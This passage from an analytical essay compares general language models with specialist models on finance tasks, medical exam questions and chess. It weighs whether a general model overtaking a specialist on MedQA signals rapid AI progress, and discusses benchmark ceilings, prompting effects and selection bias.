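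The small models, however, were clearly better than GPT-4 at classifying headlines, finding names and identifying relations. These tasks require a fixed kind of output, which the small models had been trained to produce. But their performance can fall sharply when the training text differs from the test text. The best name finder scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements and only 17.2 after training on general text. A broad specialist like BloombergGPT lacked both GPT-4's general ability and a small model's close fit to one task.

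GPT-4's lead in one of these comparisons also depended on prompting. On the single questions about reports, GPT-4 scored 68.8% without examples, almost the same as the small specialist model's 68.9%. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score to 78.0%, still below the human experts' 91.2%.

The two models also had unequal resources. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million. If that is right, BloombergGPT's cost about a twentieth as much. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's larger size might explain its advantage. The result shows that a very large general model beat a smaller specialist, but it does not show how much the same financial training would have improved GPT-4.

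Medprompt also raised GPT-4's scores on law and accounting questions, but Nori and colleagues did not compare it with specialist models in those fields, so the results don't show how long such models would have stayed ahead of general ones.

### Chess, where specialists still lead

Specialist programs have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and general language models have not come close to those programs in published tests. In *ChessArena*, more than 13 language models played over 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, and some failed to beat a player that chose its moves at random. Fine-tuning on chess brought a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters close to the level of much larger reasoning models.

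Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

*Deep Research Report* (2026), a survey on a personal website, lists the leading chess program, Stockfish, at a rating of 3,653 and the best general language model at about 1,800. With that gap, the language model would score about one point in every 43,000 games. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the exact number means little, but the gap is very large. The survey also lists a specialist from Google DeepMind, rated 2,895, that plays without searching through future moves. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, so training on chess made a large difference even without search.

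Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines the two approaches. Part of a chess program reads the board, and a small language model turns its judgment into a move and a written explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the complete system is rated 2,697. The chess component alone is rated 2,987, and the language model alone, which lost all 32 of its games, is rated 514. Adding the language model let the system explain its moves but made it a weaker player than the chess component alone.

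None of these tests included the strongest general models of late 2026, and Queen's language model is very small. General models may have improved at chess since these tests. They can also write or run a chess program, but then much of the playing ability still comes from a specialist.

Specialist chess programs have kept a long lead over general models partly because they can learn from millions of games against themselves, without relying on human-written text, and can check many possible moves before choosing one. Med-PaLM 2 had no comparable source of new medical knowledge, since its exam training used public questions that general models could also learn from. Specialist models seem most likely to keep a lead when they have data or methods that general models lack, such as private hospital records and tissue images.

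### Does a crossing foretell fast general progress?

The third and most ambitious inference is that when a general model overtakes a specialist, general AI is about to advance quickly. One case is not enough to show that such an overtaking is good evidence of rapid progress to come, although events after November 2023 seem to support the inference. Less than ten months after Medprompt, o1-preview made about half as many errors on MedQA with a plain prompt, and reasoning models also improved on most other tests that Epoch AI examined.

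GPT-4 overtook the specialist model on MedQA near the top of the scale, by only about 47 questions. Flaws in the test limit the score a model can reach through medical knowledge to about 94% to 97%. When strong models score close to a limit, a small change in prompting can reverse their order, even if their abilities hardly differ. Once scores reach the limit, a test can also fail to show when one model later overtakes another. In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported 100% on its selection of MedQA questions, a score no general model can beat.

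The multiple-choice format also made it easier for GPT-4 to overtake the specialist models. Medprompt's vote relied on a fixed list of options, and recent models lose much of their accuracy when they have to write their own answers. Overtaking specialists on an exam is therefore weaker evidence about work in which nobody supplies the options. The finance results show a similar limit, since GPT-4 led by a wide margin on questions about reports but trailed on tasks that required finding names and relations.

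Medical exams also have an unusual amount of public study material, from textbooks to thousands of practice questions, so general models had a good chance to learn the subject without being deliberately taught it. Obscure programming languages have little such material, and GPT-5.4 scored at most 11.2% in Befunge-98, even with help. A forecast based on MedQA should apply best to other subjects that people have written about extensively.

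Finally, people discuss the MedQA contest because the lead changed so quickly. Suppose specialists in ten fields kept their leads for periods spread evenly between zero and five years. On average, the shortest lead would last about five and a half months, close to Med-PaLM 2's 196 days, while the average lead would last two and a half years. Someone who heard only about the shortest lead would greatly overestimate how quickly general models usually overtake specialists. People rarely mention chess in such arguments, though specialist programs have led there for as long as general language models have existed.

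Researchers could make a more reliable forecast by choosing the fields in advance and including those in which specialists are still ahead. They would also need to put similar effort into prompting both kinds of system, use new questions that leave plenty of room for improvement, and record when each general model became available. The 2023 contest met few of these conditions. It is still good evidence for a more limited prediction, that when a specialist is trained on public text, a general model will soon be able to match it on exam questions.
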